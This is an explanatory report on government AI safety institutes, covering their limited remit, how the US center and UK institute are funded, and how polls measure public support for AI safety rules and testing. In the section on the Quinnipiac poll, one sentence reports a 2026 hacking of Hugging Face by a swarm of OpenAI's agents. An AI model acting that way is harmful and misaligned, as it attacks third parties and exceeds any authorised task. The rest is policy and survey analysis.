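# Public support for AI safety rules and the budgets of government AI safety institutes

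## What are AI safety institutes, and how are they funded?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests the most capable AI models and studies the risks they pose. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and several other governments have followed. The American institute is allocated $10 million a year, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. In polls, about eight in ten Americans favour safety rules for AI.

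The two figures may show a government ignoring its voters. That reading depends on two assumptions, neither of them obvious: that people who ask for safety rules have something like an institute in mind, and that "$10 million a year" means what it seems to mean.

### What the institutes do, and what they cannot do

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes safety evaluations as central to the work of the British, American and Japanese institutes. Staff give a model a range of tasks to see what it can do and how it behaves, looking for risks such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. Some testing happens before a company releases the model and some after.

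The institutes also do research, much of it on better ways to test, and write guidance for companies and other parts of government. The American institute set up a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and civil-society groups to help with its guidelines. *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, says it is unusual for a single government body to combine research, testing and guidance. The paper's explanation is that AI moves fast and leaves many questions open, so governments need their own staff who can do each.

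AI safety institutes have a narrower remit than the word "safety" suggests. CSIS, following the American institute's practice, uses the term only for systems at or beyond the current state of the art. IAPS reports the criticism that institutes may neglect fairness and bias. The institutes mostly do not work on problems such as biased hiring software or threats to jobs, which may lead some people to want AI rules.

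The institutes also do not make rules. IAPS lists "no regulatory powers" among the defining features of the early institutes, so they cannot license a model, fine its developer or block a release. If a test goes badly, the company or another part of government decides what to do. The main exception is the European Union's AI Office, which belongs to the same international network but also enforces the EU's AI Act. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a brief from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, argues that the office is not really a safety institute at all. Even the plans to strengthen the American body keep it voluntary. A US Senate bill, S. 3952, would write it into law under a title that begins "Voluntary artificial intelligence standards".

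Institutes also can't compel developers to take part in testing, so they can examine an unreleased model only if the developer hands it over. *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) notes that institutes therefore need good relations with the companies whose products they judge, and that critics fear this will compromise their independence. The arrangement worked well enough for a while. In 2024 Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's director, said that all the leading developers had committed to work with it on tests. But a developer can withdraw voluntary access, and a government can press it to do so. In October 2026 *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) relayed a Telegraph report that the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute before release, and had then withdrawn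 the request.

Both CSIS and the Associated Press compare the institutes with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US agency that crash-tests cars and publishes the results. The comparison fits what the institutes aim to do, but the car agency also sets national standards and can work on cars that are already on sale.

### How they began

The first AI safety institute began as a British taskforce on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The government announced the taskforce on 24 April 2023 and named its leader on 18 June, and the taskforce published a progress report on 7 September. In November the government hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where the countries attending signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. Britain turned its taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), and the United States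 announced its own institute.

The US institute, now called a center after two name changes, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Commerce Department. It had a director by February 2024, when Japan set up its own institute. In April the British and American institutes signed an agreement to work together. In May, at a second summit, held in Seoul, US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo launched an international network of institutes. Its ten initial members were the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia.

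### How money reaches the US center

In the United States, funding goes through many steps before it reaches the institute. The budget for fiscal year 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026, is a convenient example.

NIST sends a budget proposal to the Commerce Department, the department sends one to the White House budget office, and the president sends the resulting request to Congress. NIST's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) asked for $831.9 million for the whole agency. Congress can disregard a request, and in this case it largely did. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of slides from two NIST officials, puts the enacted total at $1,847.1 million. About $663 million of that was for projects that members of Congress chose themselves, but even without those projects, NIST received about $350 million more than the president requested.

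An authorizing law establishes a body or programme and may set a spending level for it, but it provides no money. The US center began without such a law. In October 2024, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that signed a letter asking Congress to pass one by the end of that year, arguing that it would give "much needed certainty" to NIST's role. Twenty months later, Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee had approved a bill to authorize the center. This seems to be the AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee sent to the full House by a vote of 29 to 0. Meanwhile, the center has been funded from the money Congress gives to NIST. It has existed because of Commerce Department decisions, which a later secretary can reverse far more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

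The appropriation is the law that lets an agency spend money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026), the House committee acted on its bill on 10 September 2025, and the president signed the final law on 23 January 2026, nearly four months into the fiscal year it funds. The text, printed in the Congressional Record's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026), lists NIST's research account as a single sum of $1,249,239,000, with no mention of the center.

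The center appears in the explanatory statement, a companion text in which the congressional committees divide up the total. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*, which accompanies a different spending bill, describes the purpose of such a text as "direction and specificity on the uses of funds". Under Section 4 of the 2026 law, that year's statement has the same standing for dividing up the money as a joint statement from House and Senate negotiators. *FY26 Appropriations*, a guide from the budget-tracking service Federal Budget IQ, quotes the two passages on AI at NIST. Congress directed "no less than $55,000,000" to NIST's AI research and measurement work and allowed "up to $10,000,000" to expand that work through the center.

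NIST must spend "no less than" $55 million on AI, but it may spend "up to" $10 million through the center. It could therefore spend $6 million through the center, or on a literal reading nothing, and still follow the instruction. The wording leaves it no obvious room to spend $15 million without going back to the committees. Read strictly, the $10 million a year in news reports is the most that Congress offered for one year, and the center can't count on receiving it. That amount is a little over 1 per cent of the $843.9 million that NIST's laboratory programmes received under the same law.

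The center's actual funding depends on the last step, the agency's spending plan. This law, signed on 23 January, gave agencies 45 days, until 9 March, to send their plans to the appropriations committees. The plan then serves as the baseline, and an agency has to follow the committees' rules to move money away from it. According to slides that Gates and Szakal presented on 16 June, NIST's plan for 2026 was still under review in the executive branch, so the division of the money was apparently not final more than eight months into the fiscal year.

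The budget process is slow, and its stages overlap. While NIST was waiting for approval of its 2026 plan, Congress was working on the 2027 budget and the administration was starting on the one for 2028. The 2027 request would raise the center's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million. (NIST's starting figure is slightly above the $10 million in the explanatory statement, perhaps because it includes other agency money.) Six weeks after fiscal year 2027 began on 1 October 2026, the Senate's version, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026), was still a committee draft. A change in public opinion in the summer of 2026 would therefore have come too late for the president's 2027 request. It might first appear in the 2028 request, unless Congress added money on its own.

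### How money reaches the UK institute

Britain sets budgets further ahead, with fewer public steps. Every few years the Treasury holds a spending review, which sets how much each department may spend in each of several coming years, with separate limits for day-to-day costs and investment. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which houses the UK institute, gets its total this way and divides it among its programmes for each financial year, from April to March. Parliament votes on the money annually, but it votes on broad departmental totals, which in practice MPs hardly ever alter. Ministers and officials in DSIT and the Treasury therefore largely settle the institute's budget among themselves, and there is no British counterpart to the line in an American explanatory statement that a member of Congress can contest.

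A funding settlement of several years should help an institute hire scarce technical staff. The Centre for Future Generations contrasts Britain's multi-year settlements with the American institute's funding, which it describes as yearly and largely dependent on whoever controls Congress. The same brief mentions a commitment to keep the UK institute's funding at its 2024–25 level every year until 2030. That commitment extended well beyond the spending review then in force, and it came from Rishi Sunak's government, which lost the election of July 2024. A new government can keep or drop such a promise when it next sets budgets.

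Chancellors also announce funding between spending reviews, usually around a Budget. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) included an additional £120 million for the institute.

### Four kinds of budget figure

A minister has pledged the £120 million, but the sentence announcing it doesn't include a number of years. The omission matters because, in the same notice, the Treasury promised £10 million "per year" for work on AI and jobs. Over one year, £120 million would be a very large increase for a body of this size, while over four years it would be £30 million a year.

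A multi-year total is usually given with the period it covers. Canada's 50 million Canadian dollars for its institute, for example, covers five years, an average of 10 million a year. A yearly budget, like the American $10 million, is what a body may spend in one year. Actual spending is a third figure, and is usually harder to find. A body that cannot hire fast enough will spend less than its budget, and NIST's research appropriation for 2026 remains "available until expended", so some of it may be spent in later years.

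Published comparisons often mix yearly budgets with set-up money and multi-year totals. The Centre for Future Generations' funding table lists £100 million for Britain, "secured until 2030", next to $10 million for the United States in 2024–25 alone, €46.5 million to set up the EU's AI Office, and a grant that Singapore made in 2022 to an older centre that later took on the role. Further down, the Centre describes the £100 million as an initial investment and the yearly funding until 2030 as a separate promise. Britain outspends the United States by about two to one if the £100 million is spread over the six years to 2030, and by about thirteen to one if it is treated as one year's money. The Associated Press compared yearly budgets in November 2026 and arrived at eight to one. The sources are two years apart, so some of the difference may reflect real changes in British funding, but most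 of the spread between two and thirteen arises because it is unclear from the table how many years the £100 million covers.

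## How strong is public support for AI safety rules and testing?

The claim that about eight in ten Americans want AI safety rules rests on several polls by different organisations. The polls got fairly similar answers even though they asked about different things, such as keeping existing rules, testing models before release, or slowing development. It is harder to say whether these answers amount to a firm demand.

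### The main American polls

In April and May 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit that promotes American leadership in technology, surveyed a nationally representative sample of adults. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80 per cent said the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly as a result. Another 9 per cent preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules, and 11 per cent were unsure. If the non-profit's interests affected the result, they probably increased support for faster development.

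Gallup's question is broader than the headline, though, because it combines AI safety with data security. People worried about stolen bank details give the same answer as people worried about engineered viruses. Gallup also did not ask which rules people wanted to keep.

In a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults, taken between 24 and 27 September 2026, 81 per cent put safety before innovation, according to a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal, *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). Only 14 per cent thought it more important to stay at the forefront of innovation, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026). The poll followed a summer of alarming news, including the hacking of the AI company Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents, but its result is within a point of what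 Gallup found almost a year and a half earlier. The comparison is rough because Quinnipiac asked a different, blunter question, but a majority of this size existed before the incidents of 2026.

A survey that the polling company Verasight ran and sponsored itself asked about something closer to what an AI safety institute does. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports on 1,690 adults surveyed on 18 and 19 June 2026. Eighty-nine per cent supported mandatory independent review of the most powerful AI systems before deployment, and the same share wanted companies to publish their safety-test results. Eighty per cent would let the federal government block a system that turned out to pose a risk. Mandatory review and a power to block would go well beyond the US center's voluntary testing.

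The AI Policy Institute, which combines research with advocacy for AI regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Of these voters, 78 per cent chose mandatory safety and security standards for the most advanced models, and 8 per cent chose no regulation. They preferred standards to a temporary ban on more powerful systems by 66 per cent to 21, but preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 to 17. In Quinnipiac University Poll's release *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), more respondents wanted companies to slow down (47 per cent) than to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety (30 per cent).

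### How opinion has moved since 2023

American unease about AI grew fastest just before the first government AI safety institutes opened. Pew Research Center (2026) regularly asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in the summer of 2023. It was 50 per cent in June 2025 and 52 per cent again in June 2026, when only 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. By this measure, public opinion settled before either Britain or the United States had an institute and has hardly changed in three years, even though AI has become much more capable.

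Pew's question measures worry about AI, which doesn't necessarily mean support for regulation. American polling on AI policy covers a shorter period. In Quinnipiac University Poll's March release, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74 per cent of 1,397 adults said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69 per cent in April 2025. That rise is not much more than sampling error could produce. Views of AI itself worsened more clearly in the same poll, with 55 per cent expecting it to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44 per cent a year earlier. Support for rules was already so high that it had little room to grow, so the change may be more in how strongly people feel than in how many want rules.

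### Britain and other countries

Support for regulation has grown more visibly in Britain. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that argues for stronger AI regulation, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, surveyed 3,513 people between 25 October and 24 November 2024. Seventy-two per cent said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 per cent in the 2022–23 survey, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025). Eighty-eight per cent thought it important that the government or regulators be able to stop the use of products that pose a risk of serious harm.

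The survey's method is among the strongest in this field. The Ada Lovelace Institute's full report, *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), reports that the sample came from a randomly recruited panel and that 62 per cent of those invited took part. It is less certain how well the findings apply to frontier AI. The researchers asked about eight uses of AI, including cancer scans, loan decisions, welfare claims, police facial recognition and driverless cars. Only general-purpose language models, and perhaps mental health chatbots, resemble the systems that the UK institute tests. "Comfort" is also a mild word, because people can say that a law would reassure them without caring much whether Parliament passes one.

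A year later the Ada Lovelace Institute put more direct questions to 1,928 UK adults. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025), an opinion article by one of the institute's associate directors, reports that 89 per cent called independent regulation of AI important and 82 per cent supported mandatory safety testing. Only 1 per cent thought independent regulation "not at all" important. *UK Compass*, a 2026 report for which YouGov surveyed 2,911 adults, reports that 85 per cent supported stronger laws to make AI safe and only 10 per cent were confident in voluntary industry guidelines.

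GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of surveys from many countries, finds general support for careful management and regulation of AI, but stark national differences in attitudes toward the technology. People in China and India are often more optimistic about AI than people in Britain or the United States. Trust in governments to manage AI well is often not high. Support for some regulation is therefore more widespread than the anxiety about AI that accompanies it in English-speaking countries.

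### How much the wording matters

The AI Policy Institute's June survey shows the effect of wording unusually well because it includes eight questions about federal oversight of advanced AI. The institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) prints every question in full, so readers can check which ones gave voters a reason to say no.

| What voters had to choose between | For oversight | Against | Not sure | Did the question include an argument against oversight? |
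|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% | No |
| Support or oppose a bill requiring safety tests before release | 71% | 13% | 16% | Yes |
| Focus on safety review or on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% | 12% | Yes |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% | 12% | Yes |
| Required review or voluntary review | 65% | 22% | 14% | No |
| Support or oppose a formal review process | 65% | 19% | 15% | Yes |
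| Standards led by government or by companies | 62% | 24% | 14% | Yes |
| Support or oppose government testing for national security risks | 59% | 23% | 18% | Yes |

All eight results come from one survey, so differences in sampling method cannot explain the 19-point range. Counterarguments don't fully explain it either. Seventy-one per cent backed a bill requiring tests after reading objections that it would slow innovation and give the government too much control, while 65 per cent chose required over voluntary review without reading any objections. The alternative respondents were given seems to matter at least as much. The most lopsided result came when the alternative was "no regulation", which few people would defend. Voluntary review, the arrangement under which the British and American institutes work, is a more serious alternative, though respondents still preferred required review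 by nearly three to one.

The question in the last row is the closest to the US center's job. It describes government experts testing advanced models before release, and includes critics' warnings of too much government influence over private companies. A comfortable majority of 59 per cent still supports the testing, but that is 30 points below the 89 per cent who told Verasight they wanted independent review.

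Part of that gap comes from the answer options. In Verasight's poll, 89 per cent supported review and 11 per cent opposed it, leaving no one undecided. The AI Policy Institute let people answer "not sure", and between 12 and 18 per cent did so on these questions. Excluding those voters, support for the bill on mandatory tests rises from 71 per cent to about 85, close to Verasight's figure. Support for national security testing rises only to 72 per cent, so the remaining gap must have other causes, probably including the mention of government.

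Support is also lower when a survey asks about stricter rules, evidently because some people who want rules do not want strict ones. A Rutgers University survey in August 2026 made people choose between strict regulation, because of AI's potential risks, and minimal regulation, to promote innovation. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 59 per cent chose strict regulation and 25 per cent chose minimal regulation.

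### Do sponsors get the answers they want?

*AI Safety Toplines* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults by the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress, found that 76 per cent thought companies should have to prove their AI systems safe before releasing them, while 12 per cent said no and 12 per cent were unsure. One would expect high support, because Demand Progress campaigns for AI regulation and its question included no opposing argument. But Gallup and Quinnipiac, neither of which campaigns on AI, found equal or larger majorities with questions that mentioned a downside. This suggests that advocacy sponsors have not inflated the headline figures by much.

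Their influence is easier to see in the presentation, which slightly overstates a real majority. *The AI Safety Majority* says its central questions "presented regulation with the counterargument attached", but the question behind the 78 per cent figure included no counterargument. It described standards that would prevent AI from helping to make bioweapons or escaping human control, and did not mention slower innovation, expense or red tape. A chart heading also says that every oversight measure tested has more than 65 per cent support among Republicans, but in the report's own topline results, 62 per cent of Republicans chose required review and 61 per cent chose government-led standards.

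Sponsors more sceptical of regulation can also find majority support for their view. ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* (2024), from a Washington think tank that generally favours light regulation of technology, reports that 56 per cent of UK respondents wanted policymakers to move cautiously before creating new laws, so as to avoid unintended consequences. That wording probably encouraged agreement, since few people want unintended consequences. In the same survey, 76 per cent wanted labels on AI-generated content immediately and 70 per cent wanted companies to be legally accountable for bad outcomes, so many of the people who endorsed caution must also have endorsed new requirements.

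### What happens when people hear both sides

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults from 30 July to 7 August 2025. It gave them a briefing and asked them to judge arguments for and against each proposal before making a decision on it. Experts from both sides of the debate had reviewed the material to make sure that it was accurate and that the arguments were the strongest available.

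In the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 79 per cent of respondents wanted AI programs to pass a government test before use, compared with 81 per cent in March 2024. Respondents gave this answer after considering arguments for and against. Between 77 and 84 per cent found the arguments in favour convincing, while 59 to 69 per cent found the opposing arguments convincing, including the argument that too much caution would hurt innovation.

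At least 48 per cent of the sample must have supported the test despite finding the most persuasive objection convincing, even if everyone who rejected the test also found that objection convincing. These supporters had seen a serious reason to say no, so their support is better evidence of a considered view than a quick "yes" to a one-line question.

The study has two weaknesses here. Its respondents came from online panels that people join by choice, with a response rate of 7.9 per cent, though the researchers weighted the results to match the adult population. More importantly, the proposal concerned AI that makes decisions about people's lives in areas such as health care, banking and hiring, and the government test would look for bias, security flaws and breaches of regulations. Most of that is outside the institutes' remit, so the study is strong evidence of support for government testing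 but only indirect evidence of support for the institutes' own testing.

### Party and age

Democrats and Republicans differ less on this issue than on most. In Gallup's survey, 88 per cent of Democrats wanted to maintain safety rules, as did 79 per cent of both Republicans and independents. The AI Policy Institute found that 82 per cent of Democrats and 77 per cent of Republicans preferred standards to no regulation. In the Maryland study, 84 per cent of Republicans supported a government test, slightly more than the 81 per cent of Democrats who did. Overall support was 79 per cent, so it must have been lower among people outside the two parties.

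More Republicans than Democrats supported government testing for national security risks (65 per cent to 56). The emphasis on national security may explain part of the gap. Opposition to Donald Trump may also contribute, since 94 per cent of Democrats in the AI Policy Institute's sample disapproved of him and some of them may have hesitated to give his administration a larger role. If so, the parties' positions could reverse under a different president.

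The strength of concern differs more between parties. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 49 per cent of Democrats were "very concerned" about AI, compared with 28 per cent of Republicans. Half of Republicans were "somewhat concerned". In *Artificial intelligence*, a chapter of the British Social Attitudes survey, Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) find that political orientation also shapes how people in Britain see AI's benefits and risks.

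Concern about AI varies more by age than by party in the AI Policy Institute's data. It found that 73 per cent of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41 per cent of those under 35. Only half of the younger group preferred required review to voluntary review. In most polls, a majority of young people still favours safety measures, but that majority is smaller than among older people.

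### What would people give up?

Poll respondents can support AI safety rules without giving anything up, and someone who has barely thought about AI can agree simply because safety sounds sensible. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 53 per cent of adults said they knew "just some" or "hardly anything" about AI. Large majorities in favour of rules among such people could reflect little more than politeness.

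Pollsters have tried to meet this objection by naming a drawback in the question. The 80 per cent in Gallup's poll accepted slower development. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 per cent were opposed. A Fox News poll in December 2025 asked voters to choose between a careful approach and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports that about eight in ten chose the careful approach and two in ten chose rapid advancement. If most people were merely agreeing with whatever sounded pleasant, naming a drawback should have lowered support more.

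But slower AI is a drawback only for people who want AI sooner. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53 per cent of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. They may see a delay as a benefit in addition to safety, in which case choosing it in answer to the question doesn't mean giving up anything they wanted.

The risk of falling behind China is a fairer test of support for safety rules, because most Americans care about it. In Gallup's survey, 79 per cent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between that aim and safety. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Republicans were more reluctant,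 but more of them favoured regulation than opposed it.

British respondents were less consistent when the Ada Lovelace Institute asked about similar trade-offs separately. Eighty-nine per cent agreed that companies should not roll out AI products until they are proved safe, even if this slows things down. But 38 per cent also agreed that it is important to keep up with other countries, even if this means lighter rules. If everyone answered both questions, at least 27 per cent agreed with both statements. Many of them probably agreed with each statement without weighing it against the other, which is a risk in any survey that does not force a choice, though a person could hold both views by wanting few rules but a firm one on safety.

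The answers to the trade-off questions therefore partly address the objection, because they show that most people will accept slower progress, and probably some loss of national advantage, in return for safety. But none of the questions was about money, so respondents did not have to choose between funding an AI testing body and lowering taxes or funding a hospital.

### Who should do the testing?

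Americans agree much more on whether AI should be tested than on who should test it. In a Gallup poll that let people choose more than one tester, 72 per cent wanted independent experts to run safety tests, 48 per cent wanted the government to run them and 37 per cent wanted each company to test its own systems. Voters polled by the AI Policy Institute favoured government-led standards over company-led ones by 62 per cent to 24, but the poll did not offer independent experts as an option.

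Many people have no settled view. When Verasight asked who should have the final say if the government and an AI company disagree about safety, 49 per cent chose the government, 16 per cent the companies and 35 per cent were not sure. When asked about a dispute between the government and Anthropic over one of its models, 56 per cent said they did not know enough to say which they trusted more. AI safety institutes employ technical experts who are paid by the government, so they do not fit clearly into any of these categories, and respondents who asked for "independent experts" may or may not have been thinking of them.

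## What do people say about the institutes themselves and about paying for them?

Pollsters seldom ask about AI safety institutes by name. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) did so in a poll for Transformer, an online publication about AI, from 19 to 21 January 2025. Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January, and the American institute was still called the US AI Safety Institute. AIPI asked the same 1,228 people about rules and about the institute, so differences between the two sets of answers can't be due to different samples.

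### Rules and the institute in one poll

| What AIPI asked about (January 2025) | For | Against | Not sure | Democrats for | Republicans for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety mandates rather than no regulation | 73% | 7% | 20% | 74% | 74% |
| Mandatory cybersecurity standards for AI companies | 68% | 9% | 23% | 68% | 66% |
| Authorizing the institute by law | 56% | 12% | 32% | 63% | 48% |
| A bill to authorize the institute and add testing facilities and prizes | 47% | 16% | 38% | 52% | 42% |
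| A foundation to raise private money for NIST | 43% | 18% | 39% | 48% | 40% |

Support for authorizing the institute was 17 points lower than support for safety mandates, while opposition was 5 points higher and "not sure" responses were 12 points higher. "Not sure" responses also accounted for most of the gap in support between mandates and the bill (18 of 26 points) and between mandates and the foundation (19 of 30). Even the foundation had more than twice as many supporters as opponents.

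Indecision explains only part of the difference in support between these proposals. Among people who gave an opinion, 91 per cent chose mandates, 82 per cent would authorize the institute, 75 per cent backed the bill and about 70 per cent backed the foundation.

The 73 per cent is also a generous baseline, because the alternative was "no regulation". Cybersecurity standards are a fairer comparison, because people simply supported or opposed them, as they did with the institute. Support for authorizing the institute is 12 points lower than support for those standards, and 9 of those points are accounted for by more people answering "not sure".

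Nearly a third of the sample had no view on authorization, even though AIPI described the institute favorably and included no argument against it. AIPI told respondents that the institute evaluates AI capabilities and risks, develops safety guidelines and aims to reduce harm to national security, public safety and individual rights. But authorization is an obscure matter, and some of these respondents may like the institute without having an opinion on its legal status.

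The hesitation probably doesn't come from dislike of government testing, because 73 per cent chose mandates under which a company could release a model only after a government oversight board had certified it. That board would be far more powerful than the institute. AIPI told respondents that the institute's standards are voluntary, which may have made it seem less useful to people who want binding rules. The poll can't separate that reason from unfamiliarity with the institute.

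Democrats and Republicans agreed about mandates but not about the institute. Republican support for authorizing it was 15 points below Democratic support, though only 14 per cent of Republicans were opposed and 38 per cent were unsure, about twice the share unsure about mandates. Joe Biden's administration had founded the institute, and AIPI described authorization as keeping it stable "regardless of administration". In the week Trump took office, some Republicans may have understood that as a way to limit his control over the institute. The party gap was 10 points on the bill and 8 on the foundation. These gaps could be partly noise, because the margin of error for each party is wider than the 3.5 points for the whole sample.

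Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* quotes Daniel Colson, AIPI's executive director, as saying that support for "core policy asks is really strong on both sides of the aisle". This is true of mandates but overstates support for the institute, which fewer than half of Republicans wanted to authorize. Transformer also noted the partisan difference and the large number of undecided people.

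### Did the poll measure support for spending?

Two of AIPI's questions come close to the subject of money, but neither measures support for a larger budget.

The bill, which would have set up testing facilities at government laboratories and prize competitions for AI breakthroughs, polled 9 points lower than authorization alone. The extra expense may have put people off, but AIPI didn't mention a price, and the bill also covered research datasets and international collaboration on standards. Some people may have disliked one of those, or been less willing to take a position on a longer list. AIPI also described the institute much more briefly in this question than in the one about authorization.

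In its foundation question, AIPI told respondents that NIST was "strapped for federal funding" and then asked about an independent foundation that could accept money from companies and philanthropists. People could reasonably oppose this because they think Congress should pay, because they want a smaller NIST, or because they doubt that AI companies should help fund the agency that tests their products. The 43 per cent in favour may include both people who want a better-funded institute and people who want to spare taxpayers the expense. AIPI did not ask whether Congress should give NIST more money.

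### Stronger bodies get higher numbers

In the same week, YouGov surveyed 2,344 UK adults online for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports 74 per cent support for making the UK institute a regulator and 82 per cent for mandatory testing of advanced models by the institute, which has no power to regulate or to require tests.

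Among ControlAI's respondents, 87 per cent supported a safety regime for AI development, 71 per cent a licensing system and 60 per cent a prohibition on smarter-than-human AI. These differences are some evidence that people considered the proposals separately. But ControlAI's summary leaves out the question wording and the share of people who were unsure, and AIPI's results show how much that share can matter. The 74 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence that the British public is keener on its institute than Americans are on theirs.

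American support is also higher for a body with the power to enforce rules. In the Program for Public Consultation's *National Common Ground Surveys* (2026), about 2,000 adults were asked whether they favoured a new federal agency that would monitor new AI programs, define best practices, make policy recommendations and enforce regulations. Eighty per cent were in favour, including 85 per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of Republicans, and 20 per cent were against. The university researchers then asked the same question in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts, and *Common Ground 2026* (2026) reports that support there ranged from 75 to 83 per cent.

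Undecided people could account for the whole difference between the 80 per cent support in the February 2026 survey and the 56 per cent in AIPI's poll who would authorize the existing institute. Hardly anyone in the February 2026 survey was undecided, and 82 per cent of the people who gave AIPI an opinion were in favour. The two polls therefore don't show that Americans warmed to the idea of a government AI body during 2025, or that the enforcement power made the agency more popular.

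A Harvard CAPS/Harris poll in the autumn of 2026 found similar support for another kind of body, a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026) reports that 74 per cent of voters wanted one. The figure might have been lower without the appealing word "bipartisan".

Unlike the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US center is not a regulator and does not have commissioners from both parties. People who want a bipartisan regulator may well approve of a larger center in the meantime, even though it would not be the regulator they asked for.

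### Who should be in charge?

Voters agree much less when they have to choose a single regulator. Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters in December 2025 who should regulate AI. Balara reports that 28 per cent chose the technology industry, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president. About one in ten wanted no regulation.

The three government answers total 61 per cent, so most voters wanted some part of government to be the overseer. But the option closest to the US center, which is part of the executive branch, was "the president", the least popular of the four overseers. Voters presumably took that to mean Trump, not a laboratory of measurement scientists.

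The poll also shows that support for caution doesn't always mean support for government oversight. Women and voters under 30 were more likely than men and older voters to favour slow, careful development, but women and younger voters preferred to let the industry monitor its own products. Men and voters aged 65 and over preferred to have Congress do it.

Part of the disagreement comes from making respondents choose only one answer. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, polled 1,022 voters while campaigning against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. Its *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reports that 73 per cent wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI. Fox would have made those voters pick one. Despite the December split, most voters also wanted Washington to act. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead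 of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 77 per cent thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation.

When surveys include outside experts among the options, respondents tend to prefer them. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from a progressive polling project, found that Americans most trusted independent experts outside both government and the AI industry to regulate AI. Gallup's respondents had also preferred independent experts to government as safety testers.

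The preference for independent experts makes it harder to use the polls to argue for a bigger institute, because a government can try to satisfy it without spending public money. At the end of September 2026, Trump announced that AI companies had agreed to voluntary measures, including third-party safety assessments, in place of new federal rules. Claims Journal reported this alongside Quinnipiac's finding that 74 per cent of Americans did not trust the leaders of those companies. Many people who ask for independent experts would probably not accept experts whom the companies choose and pay, but they haven't said that they want civil servants to do the work.

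### Has anyone asked about money?

Pollsters have hardly measured support for larger institute budgets. No published survey seems to ask people to approve a particular sum for AI safety, pay a tax for it, or choose between it and other public spending. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65 per cent of Americans thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, which is close to the usual wording of a spending question but does not measure support for spending.

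Economists have estimated how much it would be worth spending to reduce the risk from AI, but without asking the public. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by Charles Jones, starts from the value of about $10 million that American policymakers put on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per head. If the danger is spread over two decades, the same reasoning could justify spending about 5 per cent of national output every year, provided the money reduces the risk.

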